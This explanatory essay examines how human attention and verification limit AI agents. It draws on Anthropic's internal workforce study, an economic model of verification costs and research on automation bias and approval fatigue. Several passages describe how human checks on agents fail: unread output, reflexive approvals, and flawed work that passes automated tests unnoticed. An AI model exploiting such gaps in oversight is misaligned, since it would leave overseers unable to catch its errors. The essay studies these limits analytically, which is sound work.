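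The model's numbers are assumptions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of how much attention agents take. The study combined employment records, logs of agents' activity, counts of employees' output, staff surveys, calendars, internal messages and interviews with 17 employees. Anthropic was studying itself, and it sells the agents it studied. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, points out that Anthropic published only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

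By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. This ratio assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week. If they work 60, it falls to four. The ratio also counts the time of each subagent, a helper that an agent starts for part of a task, so an agent that runs five subagents in parallel for an hour adds at least five hours to the total. The ratio measures how long agents run, which is different from how much useful work they do.

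Output rose too, though by less in most jobs. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) lists the changes since December 2025. Engineers each made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code), legal staff each processed 3.1 times as many contracts, salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals and recruiters made 1.4 times as many hires. Dominguez trusts the figure for commits least. Anthropic's revenue also rose sharply over the same months, so some of the increase in deals may have come from demand for its products rather than from agents.

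To separate the effect of agents from the company's growth, Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not. They compared engineers with their own earlier output and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Output rose after adoption. The researchers acknowledge, however, that engineers adopted agents at different times for their own reasons, and an engineer starting a busy project may have had more reason to try them.

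### What the waiting time means

Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to give instructions, confirm a result or provide the next direction. The study concludes that human attention has become "the bottleneck for agent output". One engineer described having "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

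By Amdahl's law, such a share would limit how much time a faster agent could save in a single session. In a ten-hour session, the agent would work for two hours and wait for eight. An infinitely fast agent would cut the session to eight hours, while immediate answers to its questions would cut it to two. By this measure, Anthropic would save far more time by speeding up answers than by speeding up agents.

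However, waiting time is a poor measure of how much human effort a task takes. Suppose an agent asks at six in the evening whether it may add its changes to the main code, and an engineer says yes at nine the next morning. The agent has waited 15 hours for a few seconds of the engineer's attention. The study's count of agents' working hours leaves out waits longer than 30 minutes. If the 80% includes those waits, nights and long meetings could account for much of it. Even if it leaves them out, it includes coffee breaks and short meetings.

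Employees also run several sessions at once. If five sessions are each active a fifth of the time, an average of one agent is working at any moment. The engineer may be busy the whole time, with each agent waiting while she deals with the others. An idle agent also costs little, since a model uses most of its computing power when it is generating text. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A long wait does matter when somebody needs the result that day.

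### How long it would take to read everything

The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. It converted the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models generate, to words at 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At those rates, the average employee in marketing and communications would need 12 hours to read about 240,000 tokens, or 180,000 words. Hochstein gives the weekly hours for four groups of departments, and the table's other columns are calculated from those hours.

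| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Words | Share of a 40-hour week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6,360,000 | 1,060% |

The assumed speed is slightly above the average of 238 words a minute that Brysbaert found for ordinary non-fiction, and people surely read code and accounts more slowly. But nobody has to read everything an agent writes, because output tokens normally include commands, discarded attempts and code that a program can test. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers clearly leave most of the output unread. An engineer who spent a full 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of it.

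So far, the unread code doesn't seem to have caused obvious trouble. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person added to the same part of the codebase in the same month. Engineers deleted or reversed both at the same rate over the next 90 days. This suggests people can get usable code from agents without reading all of it. It is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because the comparison covers only 90 days and people who haven't read the code are less likely to notice what should be deleted.

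### Managing the agents

Anthropic's employees responded to the large volume of output by putting more effort into managing agents, termed *meta-work* in the study. This includes writing reusable instructions, having one agent review another's work and building dashboards to monitor agents. Meta-work rose from 10% of the average employee's interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These percentages measure sessions rather than working hours, and come from an automatic classifier that sorted 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. Infrastructure staff had the highest share of any group, at 29%.

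Some of this time is pure overhead, but some of it reduces later work. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that employees' written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. Fortin writes for a company that sells software for managing agents' requests, and recommends that its customers write standing instructions too. An instruction written once can guide every later agent, which turns novel decisions into routine ones. The novelty model leaves this out because it covers one task at a time and treats the agent's knowledge as roughly fixed.

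Instructions and documents also go out of date, and somebody has to find and correct them, so they keep taking human time after they are written. At Anthropic, an old document about branded merchandise still named one employee, and agents kept sending that person requests for T-shirts and mugs long after their job had changed.

Agents also waste people's attention by making minor requests seem urgent. An engineer in the study compared them to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. Hochstein argues that agents lack a good model of what the engineer is doing, so they can't judge when an interruption is worthwhile. One employee's solution was an agent that sorts other agents' requests. If that works, one person can direct more agents with the same amount of attention.

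Some coordination still takes place between people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that the median employee at a company that tripled in size over a year spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The growth explains part of the increase, but meeting time still rose 16% among technical staff without management duties. *The Novelty Bottleneck* predicts roughly this, because people who each produce more with agents have more to coordinate. In its model, a task four times as large takes a well-sized team at least twice as long and requires four times as many human hours.

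### Evidence from other companies

Anthropic makes the agents, hires people who are good at using them and doesn't have to pay an outside supplier for them, so its experience may not apply to other companies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often meant reorganising people's roles around AI. The headline quotation in Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (2026) describes moving people towards work AI can't yet do.

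The interviews also show that one person's use of AI can take up colleagues' attention. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes what some employees call a "Claude grenade", in which a heavy user of AI sends the IT team seven pages of machine-written instructions or has Claude write to the whole company. Sending seven pages takes seconds, but at about 500 words a page, each recipient needs around 15 minutes to read them, so 20 readers would spend five hours in total. The workforce study's reading loads exclude this time because they cover only what employees' own agents write.

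Other interviewees used AI for work they couldn't have done before. A former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, built a program to monitor filtration and learned from Claude that it was written in Python. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard with AI, but dropped the idea after working out what it would involve. Huxiu uses this story to illustrate the problem of who will maintain software that employees have built themselves.

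These companies were all using Claude, so the interviews miss any that tried agents and gave up. Still, the interviews suggest that when agents save people time, people often use it to produce more. Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% reduced its costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly.

An older survey found that companies gave agents much less autonomy. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). From 306 survey responses, they selected 86 systems that were in production or on trial. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

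These figures may reflect the agents' unreliability more than limits on human attention. The developers named reliability as their biggest challenge, and many had chosen simple, controllable systems over more capable ones. With a more reliable model, they might have let an agent take 50 steps even if the people supervising it had no more time. The survey also covers a period when the leading models were much weaker than today's, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date.

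The survey's findings on speed are probably less out of date. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond without causing a problem. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had agents that could work in the background, and some teams collected requests and ran them hourly or overnight. One team's agents helped clinicians get approval from insurers, which has usually taken people far longer than a few minutes. For work like this, waiting half an hour for a person to answer makes almost no difference.

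### What a person needs to know

Having time to answer an agent helps little if the person doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to identify the important decisions in each transcript and classify them by who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change.

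A typical session had about four exchanges. After each instruction, Claude took around ten actions and wrote 2,400 words, which would take about ten minutes to read at the speed assumed in the workforce study. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions, and eight when the person kept control of the details. People who keep control of the details therefore have to return to the agent about twice as often for the same number of actions.

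The model also rated how much each person seemed to know about the task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and then catches a case it gets wrong. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Much of this gap seems to reflect differences in the tasks and the people doing them. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the person's occupation and other factors, Anthropic found that output was 13% higher with each step up a five-point scale. An expert's instruction would therefore lead to about 1.6 times as much output as a novice's, compared with more than five times before the adjustment.

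Users with more expertise also succeeded more often, but most of the improvement came by the intermediate level. Novices' sessions ended in "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above. Having a software job made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

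If that is right, the knowledge agents need from people is fairly common. Most working accountants know enough accounting to direct an agent on an accounting task. But the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the person corrected Claude more often than the reverse. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore make someone look like a novice. The ratings could also err in the other direction, because the study could count a user's explicit approval as evidence of success, and novices are the most likely to approve a bad result without realising it.

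Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (January 2026) that Claude can put together an overview of research in minutes, but whether it has any real value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it. He adds that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable on those tasks.

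### Scope, volume or pace?

The 80% waiting time is evidence of a limit on how quickly a session can finish. How much that limit matters depends on the deadline. The hours people spend instructing and reviewing limit how much agent work one person can direct in a week. At Anthropic that amount grew quickly, and people kept up partly by reading a smaller share of what agents produced.

This evidence does not show that a shortage of human attention keeps AI out of whole kinds of work. At Anthropic, the range of tasks widened while attention was running short. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that non-technical employees used AI for coding twice a month per person in August 2025 and 90 times a month in May 2026. One salesperson spent three or four hours building a business dashboard that would previously have taken engineers several days.

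The computer scientist John Gustafson expected this kind of response when he answered Amdahl in 1988. He argued that people with more computing power usually take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies the idea to agents and predicts that people will use them for a growing amount of routine work.

A limit on how much work agents do can still indirectly affect which kinds of work they do. A person with 40 hours a week for directing agents can get 100 hours' worth of tasks done if the human share is 40%, or 1,000 hours' worth if it is 4%. The person gets more from handing over the tasks with the lower share, unless the others are about ten times as valuable per hour of work. Some work would then never be given to an agent, even though an agent could do it and somebody would have known how to direct it. The law firm's recruitment dashboard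 may be an example, though the firm's director may just have thought a bought product would be cheaper.

Usage records can't show how common this is, because they contain only the tasks that people chose to delegate. A company could learn more by giving some of its staff an extra day a week to direct agents. If they only delegated more of the same work, the shortage of time had been limiting how much they delegated. If they also began delegating kinds of work that they had previously done themselves or left undone, the shortage had been limiting which kinds of work they delegated as well.

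## When checking costs more than doing

A company would gain little from extra hours for directing agents if checking the agents' work cost more than the work was worth. Catalini, Hui and Wu built their model of the economy around that possibility. For each task, they compare the cost of having an agent do it with the cost of having a person verify the result.

### Two costs and four zones

In the model, the cost of automating a task is

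*c_A* = *H* / (*K_C* × (*A* + *K_IP*))

Here *H* is the task's "entropy", roughly how many different things someone would have to measure to do it well. It is low for copying figures from an invoice and high for setting a company's strategy. *K_C* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge, and *K_IP* is a firm's private knowledge, such as its records of unusual cases. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating each task.

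The cost of verifying a result is

*c_H* = *w* × *t_fb* / *S_nm*

where *w* is the wage, *t_fb* is the delay before the truth about the result comes out, and *S_nm* is the checker's experience. The delay is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience shortens the delay in effect, because a seasoned investor can often tell that a plan will fail without waiting for it to fail.

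A firm automates a task when *c_A* is below the wage. It can afford to check the result when *c_H* is below its verification budget *B*, the most it would pay to know that the result is sound. These two conditions sort tasks into four zones.

| | Checking costs less than the budget | Checking costs more than the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent costs less than the wage | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
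| An agent costs more than the wage | Artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues then add up the tasks. *m_A* is the share of all tasks that agents can do for less than the wage, and *m_H* is the share that people can afford to verify. The verifiable share, *s_v*, includes only tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is *m_A* − *m_H*.

Suppose the wage and the budget are both $100, experience is 10, and computing power times knowledge is also 10. An agent then costs a tenth of a task's entropy, and checking costs $10 for each unit of delay. The table shows these costs for four tasks with invented entropies and delays, first with this computing power and then with ten times as much.

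| Task | Entropy | Delay | Agent's cost | Cost of checking | Zone | Agent's cost with 10 times the computing power | New zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entering invoices | 100 | 1 | $10 | $10 | Safe industrial | $1 | Safe industrial |
| Approving a loan | 500 | 50 | $50 | $500 | Runaway risk | $5 | Runaway risk |
| Fixing a rare software crash | 5,000 | 2 | $500 | $20 | Artisan | $50 | Safe industrial |
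| Choosing a company to buy | 5,000 | 50 | $500 | $500 | Pure tacit | $50 | Runaway risk |

At the start, agents can cheaply do two of the four tasks, entering invoices and approving loans. People can afford to check two, the invoices and the crash fix, so the gap between the two shares is 0. Only the invoices meet both conditions, so the verifiable share is 1/4. With ten times the computing power, agents can cheaply do all four tasks, but people can still afford to check only two. The verifiable share rises to 2/4 and the gap to 1/2. The added computing power lets people safely hand over the crash fix, but it also lets agents cheaply do another task that people can't afford to check.

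The gap of 0 was misleading. An agent could already approve loans for half the wage, and nobody could afford to check them, but the subtraction offset the loans with the crash fix, which people could check but agents couldn't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the gap can be negative. They say the danger lies in *m_A* − *s_v*, the share of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. In the example, that share was already 1/4 when the gap was 0, and it then rose to 1/2. The paper still uses the gap in its later equations because the two measures are equal once agents can do everything cheaply.

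The gap can also exaggerate a change. Before the growth in computing power, agents did two tasks cheaply and people could afford to check one. Afterwards, agents do four cheaply and people can afford to check two, so the gap doubles. If the tasks are equally common, the share of the agents' work that people can't afford to check stays at half, although the amount doubles.

To check loans within its budget, the lender would need checkers with more than five times the experience, a way to learn of bad loans in less than a fifth of the time, or a budget above $500. Catalini and colleagues recommend working on all three, through simulated practice for experts, tools that reveal problems sooner, and liability rules that make firms willing to pay more for checking. They warn that more experience may not help, because experts charge more as they gain it. If doubling a checker's experience triples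 the wage, each check costs 50% more.

### Why firms deploy agents they can't check

The lender in the example has three ways to approve a loan. A loan officer costs $100. An agent with a full check costs $550. An agent without a check costs $50 plus the lender's share of the damage from its errors.

Suppose the agent's errors do $100 more damage per loan, on average, than a loan officer's. If the lender sells most of its loans to investors and bears only a quarter of the damage, the unchecked agent costs it $75 per loan in total, so it uses the agent. If it bears all the damage, the unchecked agent costs it $150, and the loan officer keeps the job. Checking costs $500 in both cases, but it keeps the task with a person only when the lender has to pay for all the damage.

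This is why Catalini and colleagues say that the verification bottleneck doesn't stop deployment. They write the hidden damage as

*X_A* = (1 − τ) × (1 − *s_v*) × *L_a*

where *L_a* is the amount of work agents do and τ, which runs from 0 to 1, is how closely their behaviour matches what people want. In this formula *s_v* means the verified part of the work that agents actually do. With 1,000 units of agent work, half of it verified, and τ at 0.9, the damage is 50 units. They call it a "Trojan horse", because bad work of this kind passes automatic tests and meets the firm's targets, and its faults show only after the feedback delay has run out.

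Each firm sets its verification budget by weighing the cost of checking against the share of this damage it must pay for. The best budget therefore grows with the firm's liability and the number of agents it uses, and shrinks as the agents become better behaved. Checking also produces tools and precedents that other firms can use, so a firm pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Catalini and colleagues expect budgets to fall to the minimum where nobody pays for failures.

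Catalini told Murray that if governments tried to hold firms back by confining AI to work alongside people, those limits would probably give way to competitive pressure.

The historical examples are weaker than the theory. Catalini and colleagues cite the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which looked very successful until it collapsed in 1998, and Zillow, an American property company whose pricing model led it to overpay for houses in 2021. But the hedge fund was run by people, not AI. Zillow took large losses itself and closed its house-buying business, so it can't have expected others to pay for its errors. The cases show that firms take on risks they haven't understood, and firms did this long before they had AI agents.

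### Where future checkers would come from

The number of people who can check AI's work may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues argue that automation erodes human expertise in two ways, which they call the *missing junior loop* and the *codifier's curse*.

The missing junior loop is a shortage of apprenticeships. Junior lawyers learn what a bad contract looks like by drafting hundreds of ordinary ones. If agents draft those, firms save money now and have fewer experienced partners later. In the simple version of the model, experience changes each year by

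*T_m* + *T_sim* − *d* × *S_nm*

where *T_m* is time spent on routine work, *T_sim* is time spent on simulated practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. It settles where what people learn equals what they lose, at (*T_m* + *T_sim*) / *d*. If people spend half their time on routine work, do no simulated practice, and lose 5% of their experience a year, it settles at 10, the figure in the earlier example.

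If automation cuts routine work to 7.5% of their time, experience eventually falls to 1.5, and checking the crash fix costs $133 instead of $20. That is over the budget, so only the invoices remain in the safe zone, even with ten times the computing power.

At these rates, experience would take about 57 years to fall to 2, the level at which the crash fix becomes too expensive to check. If experience faded by 20% a year instead, the same fall would take about 14 years. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the rate, so we can't tell from the model whether this erosion would matter before AI changes the work completely.

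The equation also makes a strong assumption, that people gain no experience from time spent checking, and the decline in the model depends on it. A junior lawyer who reviews 50 AI drafts a week, and hears from a partner which faults she missed, would surely learn something about drafting, though perhaps less than she would by writing the drafts herself.

The codifier's curse affects people who are already experts. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted agreement, the firm can keep the corrections and train the next system on them. In the formula for *c_A*, this raises *K_IP* and makes every task cheaper to automate. The experts are paid well until the system can do the work without them. As a group, they might do better to withhold what they know, but one who refuses gains little, because a competitor with similar knowledge can sell it instead.

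The same corrections can make checking easier. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this when they advise firms to collect records of failures and near misses, which help people recognise the next bad result. So the curse is a clearer threat to the expert's income than to society's ability to check.

The main evidence for the missing junior loop is that employment fell by about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, a figure Murray cites from research the paper draws on. Catalini and colleagues add that the fall is concentrated where AI replaces people's work instead of assisting it. This fits their account, but the figure measures only how many juniors have jobs. It will take years to learn whether employing fewer juniors leads to worse checkers.

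In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini's outlook for those juniors is more hopeful than the equations imply. He says AI lets them gain experience much faster than their seniors did, if they use it to build things, fail and try again. But the paper also mentions a limit to simulated practice, which is that if people can simulate a task perfectly, developers can train AI on the same simulation. Such practice would therefore best prepare people for work that agents are about to take over.

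### The case for human judgement

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, have argued for a decade that cheap machine output makes people's judgement more valuable. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) illustrates this with photography. When computers made arithmetic cheap, the digital camera parts used with it became more valuable, and the film-developing chemicals it replaced became less valuable. AI makes prediction cheap, which here means filling in missing information, and people use predictions together with judgement. University of Toronto's *AI advances to put greater value on human judgment* (2017) quotes their forecast that people with good judgement "will become more valuable, not less".

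*Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) defines judgement as the process of working out payoffs. A system might predict a 30% chance that regulators will block a merger, but the buyer still has to decide how bad a blocked merger would be. That takes thought, and the buyer would have to do the same for every other way the deal could turn out.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb later qualified their claim. Their 2018 paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, showed that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less. They also found that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved those decisions, which is close to what Catalini and colleagues predict about unchecked agents.

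The fullest version separates two abilities. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model a worker who improves a product step by step, for example a designer using drafting software. At each step the designer spots something to improve with probability γ, and the work ends when she spots nothing. They call this ability *opportunity judgment*. If each improvement is worth *M* after costs, the whole process is worth

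*V* = γ × *M* / (1 − γ)

Better software helps designers more when they are better at spotting improvements. Suppose each improvement is worth $10. A designer who spots the next one 80% of the time makes four on average before missing one, worth $40. A designer who spots it 90% of the time makes nine, worth $90. If better software doubles the value of each improvement, the first designer gains $40 and the second gains $90, so the second designer's lead grows from $50 to $100.

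*Payoff judgment* is knowing what to do once the situation is clear, as when a doctor knows which treatment suits a diagnosis. A diagnostic system usually makes this judgment more valuable too, because doctors who have it can make better use of an accurate diagnosis. But the system also leads doctors to put less effort into diagnosis themselves, and if they cut back too far, the benefit disappears. Agrawal and colleagues therefore claim that better tools always make opportunity judgment more valuable, but they don't claim this for payoff judgment.

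They conclude that as tools improve, a firm loses more by specifying judgement in advance, which full automation requires. In the designer example, imagine the firm could save $75 per product in pay by replacing the better designer with a fully automatic system that spots improvements as often as the weaker one. With the old software, the firm would lose $50 of value by doing this, so it would automate. With the better software it would lose $100, so it would keep the designer even though it uses AI more.

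### How far does the boundary retreat?

The calculation depends on the automatic system staying at 80%. If the system also learned to spot improvements 90% of the time, the reason for keeping the designer would disappear. Catalini and colleagues object that Agrawal and colleagues treat this human advantage as fixed, when it shrinks as more of the work becomes measurable. In the interview with Farsight, Catalini describes appeals to scope, taste or judgement as "mostly cope", because AI keeps turning text, images and behaviour into things a computer can score.

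Goldfarb concedes much of this. In the Justified Posteriors podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, he says he didn't foresee in 2018 how quickly language and programming would become prediction problems. He also accepts that, with enough data, a system can learn to predict people's judgement, and that people then "move up the stack" to harder decisions. But he expects limits, because there may never be enough data on some decisions, tastes change, and nobody observes what would have happened if a person had chosen differently.

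Goldfarb's example of judgement also illustrates limited human attention. The person in charge of AI at a large healthcare organisation used to build tools. Now 20 or more people try to sell him something every week, and he chooses one or two. His choice depends partly on knowing which decisions his colleagues want to keep, who has the power to resist a change, and who would put up with it unhappily. One of the hosts remarked that this seemed a good job for an AI. Goldfarb thought that was possible in principle but a long way off.

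Catalini thinks some work will stay unmeasurable, including frontier research, where progress depends on thinking of the right experiment, work that depends on agreement between people, such as politics, and deciding what is worth caring about. His claim about research already looks doubtful. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts, although the researchers had set the problems and could score the results. People are more likely to keep control of decisions about what they want, because even if a system can predict a buyer's appetite for risk from earlier deals, the buyer is free to change it.

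The two groups also mean different things by the scarce human contribution. Agrawal and colleagues mean knowing what a good result is, while Catalini and colleagues mean having time to check. A manager who recognises good work at a glance can easily judge one agent's output, but she runs out of hours when a hundred agents work at once. Both accounts can apply to her, because her judgement makes her time valuable and her hours limit how much of the agents' work she can judge.

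### How much weight the model can bear

Catalini and colleagues have not fitted their model to data. Nobody has a unit for a task's entropy or for a checker's experience, and the paper's charts use illustrative values. Wages, budgets and the growth of computing power are inputs to the core model. The prediction that the gap will widen follows from assuming that computing power grows while experience stagnates or falls. In the four-task example, checkers with six times the experience could check everything.

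Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in *Import AI 447* that he enjoyed the paper's ideas but thought its economic theory served more as "the performance of theory" than as support for the argument. He also suspected that AI had written parts of it, but admitted that he couldn't know. The equations are more useful than he allows, partly because they make the assumptions easier to see.

Catalini and colleagues calculate the cost of checking by multiplying an expert's wage by the time it takes for the truth to come out, as if the expert worked full time until then. One careful read of an 88-page merger agreement costs about $3,000 at a partner's rates. If a flaw took three years to surface, the formula would put the cost at $6.3 million, based on 2,000 working hours a year. They justify the multiplication by saying that the checker is liable for the whole period, but a lawyer can be liable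 for hundreds of agreements at once. Experience is supposed to reduce the figure, but nobody can say by how much because the formula has no unit for experience.

The formula also leaves out how much there is to read, which is odd in a model of limited human bandwidth. It treats a ten-page agreement and an 88-page one as equally hard to check if their flaws take equally long to surface. Anthropic's engineers would have needed 424 hours a week to read everything their agents wrote, and the formula doesn't count those hours. It probably overstates the burden of checking slow-moving decisions and understates the burden of checking large volumes of code.

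The zones also treat the two costs separately. Suppose a person does a task for $100, an agent does it for $90, and checking the agent's work costs another $90. The task counts as safe to automate because each cost is below $100, but the firm would pay $180 in total. Unless the person's work needs just as much checking, the firm would do better to use the person. The cost of checking can therefore keep AI off a task even when the firm can afford the check, which the four zones don't show.

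### When a check is worth its price

In the zones, a task with an unaffordable check is a risk, however rarely the agent gets it wrong. Whether a firm ought to check depends on the damage that checking would prevent. If the system gets a share *p* of cases wrong, each error costs *L*, and a check costing *c* catches every error, then checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose each error costs $1,000 and a $20 check catches every error. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, a check prevents an average of $50 in losses, so it is worth buying. If the system is wrong 0.5% of the time, the check prevents an average of only $5, a quarter of its cost. The break-even error rate is 2%, or 4% if the check catches only half of the errors.

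A better system can make checking unnecessary without making it more expensive. If the budget *B* is the most a firm should pay for a check, it is $50 for the less reliable system and $5 for the more reliable one. The $20 check fits within the first budget but not the second, so the improvement moves the task from the safe zone to the runaway risk zone, even though the task has become ten times safer. Catalini and colleagues do allow for this elsewhere. The hidden damage in their formula shrinks as τ rises, and so does the budget a firm should choose. But when they warn about the growing amount of unverified work, they give too little weight to the possibility that some of it doesn't need verifying.

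The test also distinguishes a firm that skips an unnecessary check from one that skips a worthwhile check because other people bear most of the damage. If 5% of cases contain an error and each error causes a $1,000 loss, the expected damage is $50 per case. A firm that bears only a quarter of that loses $12.50 per case, so it will decline to pay $20 for a check that would prevent the full $50. Its accounts would look much like those of a firm whose system hardly ever fails. Telling the two firms apart requires knowing the error rate and who pays for the errors.

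An average error rate can hide large differences between cases, especially when a system's ability is uneven. A system that is wrong 0.5% of the time overall might be wrong 4.1% of the time on the hardest tenth of cases and 0.1% on the rest. Checking is then worth $41 a case on the hardest tenth and $1 on the others. A firm that can recognise the hard cases should check only those, which takes a tenth of the reviewers' time. If it can't recognise them, it has to choose between checking every case, which costs too much, and checking none, which misses the hard cases where most of the errors occur.

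Rare disasters are harder to handle. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb asks whether people should behave differently with a system that is right 99.99% of the time than with one that is right 99.9999% of the time. If an error would cost $1,000, the expected loss is ten cents at the lower accuracy and a tenth of a cent at the higher, and neither justifies a $20 check. If an error would cost $10 million, the expected losses are $1,000 and $10, so the check is worth buying only at the lower accuracy. Goldfarb thinks that how much to spend on avoiding an error is a matter of judgement, even if the system is far better than any person.

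All of this requires a known error rate, and measuring the rate of rare failures takes a great many cases. The rate also has to apply to the conditions the system will face next. A lender that has only seen its agent approve loans in good years doesn't know how often the agent will be wrong in a recession. The agent's recorded error rate may be 0.5%, but the lender can't tell whether to pay for the check until the next recession comes.

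## When people approve work they have not checked

Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will often find it profitable to use AI's work without verifying it. Many organisations instead keep a *human in the loop*, a person who must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Research on automation, much of it older than language models, suggests that these reviewers often approve work they haven't checked.

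### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft in which engineers had automated what they could and left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed. Better automation gives operators less practice, even though the failures that remain take more skill to handle.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. An operator who has only watched for a year may be inexperienced again, yet has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge also reported a concern that supervisors of the first automated plants relied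 on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, which their successors would never have. Catalini and colleagues raise much the same concern about the missing junior loop.

On watching for faults, Bainbridge cites Mackworth's experiments as showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch something on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

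Bainbridge saw a further problem in having a person check a machine that makes better decisions. The computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for checking its decisions. She calls the operator's job "an impossible task", which is too pessimistic where checking is easier than doing. A mathematician who could never have found a proof can still run it through Lean, and a lawyer who writes worse briefs than a model can still look up the cases it cites.

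Her paper also describes a plant where operators kept automation out on night shifts by switching the process to manual unless managers were present. In *Ironies of Automation*, a later paper named after hers, Strauch considers the ironies still unresolved.

### How reviewers miss errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, much as baggage screeners search for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

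Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of errors when an AI system is more reliable, but fewer errors can still get through overall. If reviewers missed errors at those rates, 3.5% of outputs would contain an unnoticed error when the system was wrong half the time, and 0.3% when it was wrong 1% of the time. A firm that looked only at its results would have little reason to worry about its reviewers.

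*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested it in 1999 with students doing a simulated flight task, some of whom had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. They followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable showed otherwise. Inattention may be part of the cause. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that people pay less attention to whatever a machine is already handling.

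Agents that ask permission before each action cause *approval fatigue*. Most requests are harmless, so people get used to saying yes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people check repeated requests less and less carefully until they approve them by reflex, often long before a failure reveals the problem. The approval log doesn't show the problem, because it records the same "yes" whether or not anyone read the request.

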